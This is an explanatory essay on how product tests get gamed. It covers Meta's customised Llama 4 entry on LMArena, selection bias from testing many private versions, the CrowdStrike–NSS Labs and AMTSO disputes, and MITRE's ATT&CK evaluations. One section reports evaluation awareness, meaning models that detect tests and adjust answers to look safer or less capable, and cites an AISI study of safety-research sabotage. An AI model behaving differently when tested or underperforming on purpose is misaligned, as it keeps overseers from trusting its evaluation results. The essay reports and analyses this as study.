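LMArena, first called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. An AI model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

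When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download in April 2025, an unreleased "experimental chat version" of the model was already in second place on LMArena. The Decoder (2025) reports that this version fell to fifth when LMArena corrected for length and formatting, and that the released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The published votes showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

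The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, since scores in the ranking were often close together. But someone who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second did not get the model that had been tested. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Meta had partly disclosed that its entry was customised. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the entry's name included the word "Experimental" and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions and said quality was uneven elsewhere because services were still setting the model up. That might explain some users' complaints, but it does not explain why Meta had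 entered a different model.

### Publishing the best of many

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million LMArena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In a smaller sample from January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 unreleased models that Meta was testing under false names before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. A developer could see the private scores and release whichever model did best. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models, as they disclosed.

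Choosing the best score raises the published figure even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose every version has a true score of 1,200, and luck in the voting makes each measured score either 10 points too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A developer who tests one version will score 1,200 on average. With two versions, the better score is 1,210 unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.75 × 1,210 + 0.25 × 1,190 = 1,205. With five versions, all come out low one time in 32, and the average rises to about 1,209.

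Real errors vary in size. If they are independent and normally distributed, the average gain depends on the number of versions and on the standard deviation of the errors, which measures their typical size.

| Equally good versions tested | Average gain, 5-point error | Average gain, 10-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues disagreed with LMArena about the size of the effect. Their paper gives inconsistent results for its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the 5-point column above. LMArena's estimate is more believable as a measure of luck alone,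 but versions also differ in quality, and a developer who tests many of them can find the one that voters like best.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. This is true, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But a developer who could withhold the lower score would have gained four places from that noise. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 38 points and ranked nine places apart.

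Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say how much the company gained. The number of versions isn't enough to work it out, because similar models tend to fail the same questions on a fixed benchmark, and an extra version therefore adds less chance of a lucky high score than an unrelated model would. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions could be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are.

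Leaderboards can overstate the winner's score even when nobody hides anything, because the top model probably benefited from luck as well as ability. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the overstatement ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. Their correction lowers the leaders' score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

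### LMArena's new rules

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also promised to "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy was unclear on this. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

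LMArena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison thought this missed the point, because a developer could still test dozens of models and quietly drop the rest. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, say, three private versions at a time.

LMArena adopted neither proposal. Under its rules dated 27 May (LMArena, 2025), if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score was provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes help because a model that was lucky in earlier votes is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. But if the site pooled 2,000 new votes with 3,000 earlier ones, an 11-point bonus from luck would shrink only to about 7 points.

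Arena's rules of 30 April (Arena, 2026) drop the threshold of 10. Any score based on pre-release votes is now preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public model. Developers may still test several versions in private, and the rules don't require them to disclose how many.

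Fresh votes also can't correct for a model tuned to voters' tastes. LMArena shares conversations from private tests with the developers, much as Tencent's software reported back to its maker. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to its own voters.

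### Checking the public version

The remedy in both fields is for testers to obtain the public version themselves and check it again later. This would have exposed Qihoo's settings, and it did expose the gap between the two versions of Maverick. LMArena could compare them because Meta had published the released model as a file, which anyone can download and test again in a year.

Many AI models run only on their developers' computers. A tester sends requests over the internet and never holds a copy, so the developer can alter the model or its standing instructions without notice. OpenAI, for example, repeatedly updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, as Willison recorded in 2025. LMArena's 2025 rules required companies hosting another developer's model to keep it unchanged while it was listed, but included no such requirement for developers hosting their own. A second test can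 show that a score has changed, but the tester can't return to the earlier model to find out why unless the developer keeps it available.

Even if the model tested is the unchanged public version, the test may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title term for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and warns that some models can adjust their answers to appear safer or less capable. Tencent's engineers had to write a list of file names, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

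System cards from 2026 report more signs of this. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to say it was being tested. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic again called the rates of evaluation awareness "significant". A model that mentions a test may not behave differently because of it, but such remarks give a developer less reason to assume that a good safety score will hold outside the test.

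Testers can try to make the test look like ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, could tell tests from real use when prompted to. But none could do so reliably in a simulation AISI built to resemble a coding assistant's work inside an AI company. The four models are older than Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, which might recognise the same simulation. AISI also has to guess which details might give a test away, whereas AV-TEST knew which clue Tencent's product was using and could remove it by renaming the files.

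## The lawsuits between NSS Labs, CrowdStrike and AMTSO

Tencent threatened to sue the laboratory that caught it. CrowdStrike, an American security vendor, went further. In February 2017 it asked a federal court to stop the testing company NSS Labs from publishing a poor rating of its product Falcon. The judge refused. The following year NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, accusing them of organising a boycott. Neither case reached a trial, so no court settled the main factual disputes.

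### Two private tests and a public one

In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to privately test Falcon, which protects laptops and other computers with the help of CrowdStrike's servers. The contract barred NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's confidential information in a public test without written approval. CrowdStrike considered the first round inaccurate, and NSS Labs tested again. In Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails In Bid To Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results*, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, says that the company paid $150,000 for the two rounds and that NSS Labs had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious.

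While the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS Labs said it also planned to put Falcon in a public comparison. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS Labs got a copy through a reseller, Constellation. CrowdStrike called this a "sham transaction", according to CyberScoop's *How a failed lawsuit trailed CrowdStrike into the RSA Conference* (2017). CrowdStrike's standard terms forbade customers to let third parties use the product, and also forbade "any competitive analysis on the Products".

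These terms resemble the DeWitt clauses in database licences, but CrowdStrike could enforce them without going to court. Kurtz said CrowdStrike cut off NSS Labs' access to Falcon as soon as it discovered the test.

CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present its report at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event in San Francisco. Judge Gregory Sleet turned down the request on 13 February. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* sets out the reasons:

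- *Breach of contract.* The judge saw no convincing evidence that NSS Labs had used anything from the private tests in the public one. It might have broken the contract by failing to return or destroy its private copy of Falcon, but money could compensate for that.
- *Interference with Constellation's contract.* Nothing showed that NSS Labs knew Constellation's terms. Any breach had also already happened, so there was nothing left to prevent.
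- *Trade secrets.* NSS Labs had run a "black box" test, which means attacking the product from outside and recording what it stops. Its report revealed nothing about how Falcon detects threats.

The judge also compared the harm to each side. CrowdStrike could publish a rebuttal if the report was wrong. NSS Labs could hardly stay in business if every vendor that disliked its methods could block a report, and a delayed report would soon be worthless because products change quickly.

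Finally, the judge cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a federal law that voids standard-form contract terms that restrict a customer's assessment of a product's performance. He treated the act as evidence that the public has an interest in such assessments, but did not use it to strike out CrowdStrike's terms. The ruling made it harder for a vendor to stop publication at the last minute, but it left in place licence terms that ban testing.

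### Was Falcon's protection switched on?

The report came out on 14 February. NSS Labs tested products from 13 vendors and gave two of them its lowest rating, "Caution". Falcon was one of the two and ranked 12th, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing* gives both sides' accounts of what went wrong. CrowdStrike said that NSS Labs had tested Falcon with all its prevention features switched off, and pointed out that the report itself called the test incomplete. Vikram Phatak, the head of NSS Labs, replied that the test was incomplete because CrowdStrike had remotely disabled the product partway through. He added that Falcon had stopped some attacks, which it would not have done with every prevention feature off.

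In both accounts, CrowdStrike cut off the product. Phatak's argument is good evidence against CrowdStrike's claim that everything was off, but Falcon could have stopped some attacks with only part of its protection working.

CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* quotes the statement NSS Labs issued as part of the deal. In it, NSS Labs said that its testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", and apologised for publishing inaccurate results.

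NSS Labs had therefore conceded the main point. But a company may sign such a statement to end an expensive lawsuit, and outsiders don't know what NSS Labs received in return. It is also unclear from the quoted passages whether CrowdStrike had disabled the product. Judge Sleet had described the results as "likely true", but this is weak evidence because he ruled within three days and without a full evidentiary record. Anyone who used the 2017 report to choose a product had to wait 27 months for the correction.

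### The Testing Protocol Standard, step by step

AMTSO was already writing rules for this kind of dispute. Its members approved a draft in May 2017, after what Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* called several recent controversies over published tests. They adopted the final Testing Protocol Standard on 22 May 2018. Laboratories still use it, and AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) refers to version 1.3. Under the first version, as published by AMTSO, a public test goes through these steps:

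1. *Notice.* The tester informs vendors no more than two months and no less than five business days before the test starts. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days. The tester can write to vendors directly or post the plan on AMTSO's website.
2. *Test plan.* The plan states the test's purpose, the kinds of threat, the method, the product versions and settings, the scoring, and how to dispute a result. It also gives a reasonable amount of information about where the samples come from.
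3. *Participation.* Any vendor in the test may become a participant at no extra charge. It must then disclose any feature that it knows prevents accurate testing, and any unusual difference between the tested product and the one customers get. AMTSO calls the second problem the "Golden Sample" issue, and Qihoo's altered copies were an example.
4. *Conduct.* Vendors must not change a product during the test in order to affect the result, though ordinary updates are fine. If a product behaves very strangely, the tester must try to reach the vendor before calling it defective.
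5. *Disputes.* Participants may check how the tester configured their product and ask for its logs. They challenge individual results through the process in the test plan, and the tester corrects any errors that come to light during the dispute period. AMTSO doesn't fix the length of that period.
6. *Comments.* Participants may attach comments to the published test, and the tester may answer each one once. A vendor that declined to participate may only explain why.
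7. *Disclosure.* The final report states who funded the test, any significant conflicts of interest, what other services the tester sells to vendors, and how it obtained the products.
8. *Compliance check.* The tester sends AMTSO the plan, the results, the comments and a signed declaration. AMTSO then decides whether the test followed the standard and lists those that did. It does not check private tests.

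The fourth and fifth steps might have prevented much of the argument over Falcon. NSS Labs would have had to call CrowdStrike when the product stopped working, and CrowdStrike could have checked the settings before publication. But CrowdStrike would first have had to become a participant, and AMTSO only encourages vendors to supply their products to testers.

The standard regulates procedure and leaves the difficulty of the test to the tester. AMTSO warns that it does not "assure the accuracy of test results". The standard sets no minimum number of samples and no limit on their age. A laboratory could announce a test of how well ten products detect 100 viruses from 2010, explain where it got them, name its sponsor and answer every dispute. The test could comply even if all ten products scored 100%. AMTSO may attach a comment if a test departs from its guidelines, but a reader who sees only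 the confirmation of compliance can't tell whether the test was difficult.

### The accusation of a boycott

NSS Labs refused to follow the standard, although one of its employees had sat on the working group that wrote it. On 18 September 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO in a federal court in California.

NSS Labs objected mainly to giving vendors advance notice of tests. It argued that a vendor could tailor its product to a test plan, and compared this to a student seeing the questions before an exam. The comparison is exaggerated, because a test plan does not have to identify the samples. But the worry is reasonable, because Tencent had needed only the names of the programs in AV-TEST's speed test to make its product look faster.

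The larger accusation was that vendors had used the standard to shut NSS Labs out of the market. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* summarises what NSS Labs alleged:

- In February 2017, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer organised a meeting of vendors in San Francisco. They agreed that AMTSO would adopt standards and that they would not deal with any laboratory that ignored them.
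- On 19 May 2018, three days before the final vote, Mark Kennedy of Symantec emailed AMTSO's members. He wrote that Symantec would use the standard for all the private tests it commissioned and would not deal with a testing company that did not follow it. Other vendors made similar announcements at a meeting in Portland two days later.
- Vendors far outnumbered testers in AMTSO and outvoted them when it adopted the standard.
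- Vendors also agreed to write licences that banned comparative tests and stopped customers from lending their copies to testers.

Together, these steps would have hurt both parts of NSS Labs' business. Vendors would have stopped paying it for private tests, and the licences would have made it hard to get products for public tests.

The defendants denied the accusation. AMTSO answered that vendors and testers had written the standard together and that nobody had to follow it. CrowdStrike, in SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry*, called NSS Labs a "pay-to-play testing organization" and pointed to its testing by AV-Comparatives and SE Labs. ESET's defence was that it had voted against the standard. NSS Labs' lawyer argued in court that ESET had wanted a stricter one, an argument that was not in the complaint. Symantec called the claims baseless but chose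 not to contest the conspiracy allegations in its motion to dismiss.

Vendors also had independent reasons to avoid NSS Labs. In April 2018, ESET's Tony Anscombe complained that NSS Labs had promised to correct errors in its 2017 results but never publicly corrected all of them. Such reasons matter legally because a vendor is generally free to stop hiring a laboratory it distrusts, while an agreement among competitors to do so can be illegal. Kennedy's email is the most suggestive item in the complaint because in it he told competitors what Symantec would do. But he announced only Symantec's decision, which the company might have made alone.

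### Why the suit failed

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that they harmed competition. Courts judge other agreements under the more lenient "rule of reason", by examining their actual effect on the market. A 2004 law guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to standards bodies whose procedures meet certain conditions, and AMTSO claimed its protection.

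The US Justice Department unexpectedly intervened on 26 June 2019. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) pointed out that the law protects only bodies with a "balance of interests", and that AMTSO had conceded that "vendors do numerically outnumber testers". The department added that requiring 70% of the votes, for example, does not ensure consensus when one group holds nearly all of them. It wanted AMTSO to prove that it qualified for the protection, but did not argue that AMTSO had taken part in a boycott.

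Baron and Larouche (2019), in *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development*, agreed that AMTSO should have to meet the condition but thought the department understood balance too narrowly. They argued that a body can achieve balance in various ways and that a court should look at all its procedures together. AMTSO's lawyers at Schwabe objected in *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* that the law would be of little practical use if small non-profit bodies had to go to trial to show that it covered them.

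Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the complaint on 13 August 2019 without deciding that question. At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they amount to a legal claim. Freeman found several gaps in the complaint.

The *per se* claims failed mainly because the standard was voluntary and AMTSO had given a plausible reason for it, that tests are fairer when testers and vendors communicate. NSS Labs had also not shown that anyone cut it off from a market it needed. The judge could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up "1% or 100%" of its potential vendor customers. Under the rule of reason, NSS Labs had to define the relevant markets and show harm to competition as well as to itself, and it had done neither. The complaint also gave no facts plausibly tying ESET or AMTSO to an agreement.

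The court therefore never decided whether the alleged boycott took place. The judge allowed NSS Labs to try again. According to *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (2020), a later ruling on legal fees by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NSS Labs filed an amended complaint on 31 August and the defendants asked the court to dismiss that one too. NSS Labs withdrew the suit on 3 December, the day before its reply was due, according to Symantec's law firm, WSGR. NSS Labs' press release (2019) describes the withdrawal as "without prejudice", which left the company free to sue again.

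Both sides claimed to have been right. In SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, Jason Brvenik, who had succeeded Phatak at NSS Labs, said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure". An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit". AMTSO did not say whether it had changed anything.

The case suggests how far a testing body can go without violating antitrust law. Judge Freeman cited earlier cases in which courts found possible antitrust violations because someone had threatened a standards body with lawsuits or packed its membership with paid supporters. She found no such coercion here, and AMTSO's position was much stronger because laboratories could ignore its standard. But buyers don't benefit from a standard that laboratories ignore, and SecurityWeek pointed out when NSS Labs sued that AMTSO's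 rules work only if testers use them, while any attempt to make testers use them can look like a conspiracy.

The TPC has less of a problem because its members mostly make rules for publishing their own results, while the vendors in AMTSO make rules for the companies that test their products.

### Closure and return

NSS Labs shut down on 15 October 2020 and blamed "Covid-related impacts". In Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020), Bob Walder, who founded the original company, doubted this because staff can test security products remotely. Phatak had heard that the cause was "internal strife" at Consecutive, the private equity firm that had quietly bought NSS Labs a year earlier. He thought NSS Labs could have survived without Consecutive's money if there had been no pandemic.

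The company's troubles had started earlier. It had raised venture capital to build a product that continuously checked customers' defences, but few companies bought it. Phatak called the decision a mistake. A former employee told SearchSecurity that NSS Labs had been running out of cash (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, 2020). Lorek, the publisher of Silicon Hills News, reports that NSS Labs received a federal pandemic loan of between $1 million and $2 million in April 2020 to keep its 47 employees.

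The lawsuits may have contributed. Some former employees thought the antitrust case had been expensive and was practically unwinnable, but they did not know the legal bills. Another said vendors were losing confidence in NSS Labs because its tests seemed unreliable and not transparent enough, which hurt the company because most of its revenue came from vendors. A boycott would have hurt it in the same way, so we cannot tell from the lost business whether there was one.

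Inside Cybersecurity's *NSS Labs relaunches to conduct product testing* reported that Phatak bought some of the old company's assets and relaunched it as NSS Labs 2.0 in July 2025, five years after the closure. Its partners and executives now own it, and by 2026 it had also turned to AI. It sells confidential tests to security vendors and to companies that buy their products. It is also the testing partner of CyberRatings.org, a non-profit that Phatak founded after the closure and that publishes results for everyone. A separate body therefore publishes the results, but the company running the tests still has vendors as customers.

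### Who pays the laboratory

A laboratory can charge vendors for tests, charge readers for reports, or sell vendors the right to advertise their results, and each source of income creates a different problem.

NSS Labs relied on the first two. Vendors paid for private tests. Walder said that the company ran its public comparisons "on our dime", and it then sold the reports. The full 2017 comparison cost $2,500 and a single-product report $750, according to the Orange County Business Journal. NSS Labs would have had to sell 60 copies of the full comparison to match the $150,000 that CrowdStrike alone paid for two private tests. That gives a laboratory good reason to keep vendors happy, even if it never changes a score.

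A laboratory would be more independent if its readers paid for its reports, but the most valuable findings are easy to pass on. Anyone who read the Orange County newspaper learned for free that Falcon had come 12th out of 13. A high price also keeps the details from smaller companies, which are the least able to run their own tests.

Vendors will pay to advertise a good result, as AV-Comparatives' logo fees show. Cylance came third in the 2017 comparison and issued a press release about its "Recommended" rating. But vendors with poor scores have nothing to advertise, so a laboratory that depends on these fees earns more when more products do well. Competition between laboratories could strengthen the incentive to give good scores, because a vendor can advertise whichever test it did best in.

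In its 2019 comparison, NSS Labs removed the names of vendors with low scores and "Caution" ratings. Brvenik described this new approach to SearchSecurity as "promote, not demote". Under this policy, the 2017 report would not have named Falcon among the poor performers, and a buyer could not have told whether Falcon had failed or NSS Labs had never tested it.

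## MITRE's security product tests without scores

NSS Labs stopped naming low scorers in its 2019 comparison. By then MITRE, an American non-profit that does some of its cybersecurity work for the US government, was already publishing tests without scores. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate a known group of attackers, run the same attack against every participating product and record what each one detected at each step. Anyone can read the records online, but MITRE doesn't name a winner.

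### Replaying a real attack

The tests cover endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor a company's computers for signs of an intruder. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the steps intruders take, which MITRE introduced in 2015. It groups these steps by purpose (tactic) and method (technique). For example, staying on a computer after it restarts is a tactic, and editing the Windows registry is one technique for it.

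Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE prepares a round. Analysts choose a hacking group and piece together its methods from threat reports and samples of its malware. Engineers then build a network and write tools that attack it as the group would. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces one scenario from the 2022 round. Someone opens a Word document that arrived by email, and hidden code in it downloads a malicious program. The program contacts the attacker's server, sets itself to run again after a restart and lists what is running on the computer. It then fetches a second program, which searches Outlook for passwords.

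In the detection test, MITRE lets the attack run to the end. For each step, it records how much the product understood:

| Result | What the product showed |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | The step happened, but the product did not call it malicious |
| General | The step was malicious |
| Tactic | The step was malicious, and why the attacker took it |
| Technique | The step was malicious, why the attacker took it, and how |

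Only the last three count as alarms. MITRE also marks alarms that came late or appeared only after the vendor changed the product's settings. In the 2024 round, vendors had a day to make such changes before a retest.

Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) compares the evaluations to an open-book exam, because vendors know in advance what sort of attacker to expect. MITRE's Lex Crumpton told Dark Reading, in *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*, that vendors get a document setting out the scope but don't know which techniques MITRE will pick from it. They can still prepare for a group whose methods are already public. The research firm Forrester concludes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* that detecting such an attack is the least a security product should do.

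### Why MITRE does not rank products

MITRE Engenuity, a MITRE offshoot, ran the tests for some years. Its *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that staff work with vendors separately to see how their products detect threats "in their own way". The evaluations are partly a workshop where vendors find and fix weaknesses. SE Labs keeps such work private, while MITRE publishes everything and relies on leaving out the scores.

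Any ranking would also need a rule for comparing different kinds of detection. Shen and colleagues propose a "confidence" score that gives a product 4 points for each step it identifies by technique, 3 for tactic, 2 for a general alarm and 1 for telemetry alone, then divides the total by the maximum possible for the steps it detected. Suppose two products each detect 100 steps. Product A identifies the technique in 50 and records the other 50 only as telemetry, so it scores (4 × 50 + 1 × 50) / 400 = 0.63. Product B raises a general alarm for all 100, twice as many alarms as A, but scores 200 / 400 = 0.50.

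A company whose analysts search the records themselves might prefer A, while one that waits for alarms would want B. Shen and colleagues admit they chose the weights by intuition. MITRE had good reason to let buyers choose their own weights, but in practice vendors chose them first.

### Several vendors at 100 per cent

Within minutes of MITRE releasing the results of a test round based on two criminal groups, Carbanak and FIN7, a vendor emailed Forrester to say it had "dominated". MITRE Engenuity's only defence against such claims was a notice that it did not endorse or validate other people's interpretations of the results.

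In the 2023 round, Palo Alto Networks claimed to be the only vendor with a perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage. According to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks counted steps that had raised an alarm, whereas CrowdStrike and Microsoft also counted steps their products had recorded as telemetry without raising one. All three claims could be true. The difference matters to customers because telemetry helps an analyst who is already investigating but doesn't alert anyone to an attack.

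The Carbanak and FIN7 round shows how much such counts can differ for a single product. CrowdStrike advertised 100% coverage of the attack's 20 steps. MITRE had divided those steps into 174 substeps. Shen and colleagues found that CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of the substeps and raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 it recorded.

| What one counts | CrowdStrike's result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, as CrowdStrike advertised | 20 of 20 | 100% |
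| Substeps the product recorded | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Substeps that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 | 37% |

Shen and colleagues think the records contradict the claim. The figures are compatible if CrowdStrike counted a step as covered whenever its product detected any part of it, but that would be a very easy standard. The steps averaged about nine substeps each. A product with an independent 50% chance of detecting each substep would detect at least one of nine in 511 cases out of 512, and would have a 96% chance of covering all 20 steps.

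The 37% figure is unfair in the other direction. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* points out that some techniques MITRE tests, such as opening a command shell on a Unix computer, are often harmless. A product that raised an alarm every time one of these occurred would be unbearable to use, and an analyst may need only one good alarm to discover an attack.

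A simple count also gives every miss equal weight. To see which ones mattered, Shen and colleagues mapped how each step in the 2022 round led to the next. In the Word document scenario, a product that failed to detect the malicious program starting would have trouble connecting later steps to earlier ones, but missing a minor file that Word loaded along the way would make no difference. The full attack involved six computers, so an analyst should have seen six connected chains of events. Of the 30 products, 25 showed the chains intact on the computers they supported, but Rapid7's records split them into 13 pieces.

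MITRE had published everything the researchers needed to expose CrowdStrike's selective claim, but they did so two years or more after the round, and publication hadn't stopped the company from making the claim. Few buyers will do the same analysis, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many security staff struggle to interpret the results. The TPC can fine a member for an advertisement that departs from its official figures, but MITRE has no official score to compare an advertisement with.

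### Protection, false alarms and alert volume

MITRE has since added protection tests, in which products may block the attack, because a detection test doesn't show whether a product would have stopped it. Of the 30 vendors in 2022, 22 took these tests. All but one blocked the attack that began with the Word document, most of them as soon as the document opened. Only 12 stopped the attack in a shorter test, in which the attacker copied the contents of the disk and the registry. Shen and colleagues argue that products need data on the earlier steps to classify such actions, but also note that the attacker was stealthier at this point.

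A product that blocks early or raises alarms about everything looks good in a test that contains only attacks. According to Forrester, some vendors had issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. In 2024 MITRE therefore mixed harmless activity into the attacks, counted false positives and published the number of alerts. It also split the protection test into short sequences, because when a product blocks the first step of a long attack, testers can't see how it would handle the rest.

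The new measures showed that some products raised many false alarms. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, told CyberScoop that certain vendors had "100% detections, but their false-positive rate was also 90%" (*Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors of ransomware*). Given 100 malicious actions and 1,000 harmless ones, such a product would raise 1,000 alarms, 900 of them false.

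Techzine reports that even though MITRE measured noise, some vendors chose settings to suit its criteria and turned all kinds of background activity into alerts, which no customer could tolerate. It also faults the 2024 test because one missed alert could cause a second failure later. Readers could still use the false-positive figures to discount detection rates that vendors had reached this way.

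In 2025 MITRE included a protection test in which every action was harmless. Forrester reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked at least one of those actions. MITRE had to drop another test, in which an attacker tampered with a company's login system, because it could not reliably separate the malicious actions from ordinary administration and so had no basis for marking a product wrong.

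The extra data also gave vendors more figures to choose from. According to *CrowdStrike hits 100% in latest MITRE ATT&CK tests* (Mitchell, 2025), CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Sophos also reported full detection coverage, but its product generated hundreds of alerts, while CrowdStrike's generated a handful for each scenario. VectorCertain, a vendor that did not take part, announced in *The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks* that no product had blocked more than 31% of attacks and that CrowdStrike and Cybereason had tied for first.

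CrowdStrike's protection result was thus either 100% or 31%. VectorCertain seems to have counted each of the attacker's actions separately, so a product that stopped an attack at the fourth action would get no credit for the first three. That is a harsh way to judge a product that prevented the damage. VectorCertain claimed a 100% block rate for its own product, based on 14,208 tests that *MITRE Cybersecurity Evaluation Reveals Industry-Wide Protection Gaps, VectorCertain Claims 100% Block Rate* describes as internal.

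### Three large vendors leave

The evaluations grew from 12 participants in 2018 to 30 in 2022, then shrank to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round on 13 June. *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* (Selvaraj, 2025) explained that the company wanted to put all its resources into its own security programme and new products. On 12 September SentinelOne (2025) gave much the same reason for withdrawing, as did Palo Alto Networks, which boasted in its announcement of "100% technique-level detections" in the previous two rounds.

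Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that taking part required a great deal of vendors' staff time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), he also conceded that MITRE might have made the test too hard that year, and that a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's aims had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, pointed to the test's new count of alerts and its first use of cloud systems.

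Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily to win publicity. But his own company stayed in the 2025 round and publicised its perfect scores. Microsoft had also used the 2024 results to promote its product six months before it withdrew.

After two rounds at 100%, Palo Alto Networks could only repeat the result or do worse, and repeating it would take months of engineers' time. A vendor with poor results has an even simpler reason to leave. Eleven of the 19 participants from 2024 did not return, many more than the three whose departures made headlines.

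These departures make the 2025 results hard to interpret. Techzine reports that about two thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack in 2024, while the average in 2025 was close to 100%. Products may have improved, but the average would also have risen if the weaker ones had left. Techzine thought such high scores made the test hard to take seriously, whereas Clancy worried that it was too difficult. Both could be right if the test required so much preparation that only vendors confident of a good result entered.

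Vendors choose whether MITRE tests their products, which avoids the kind of fight CrowdStrike had with NSS Labs. But the evaluations last only as long as enough vendors expect to benefit from them. AMTSO's standard, by contrast, allows a laboratory to refuse a vendor's request to be left out.

Trifiletti attributed the changing numbers to the "natural tempo of the program" and promised more consultation with vendors and security staff for 2026. In February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme. Field Effect (2026), which sells security monitoring as a service, announced in May that it would take part in MITRE's tests that year but did not say which ones. VectorCertain said it had enrolled in the next enterprise round.

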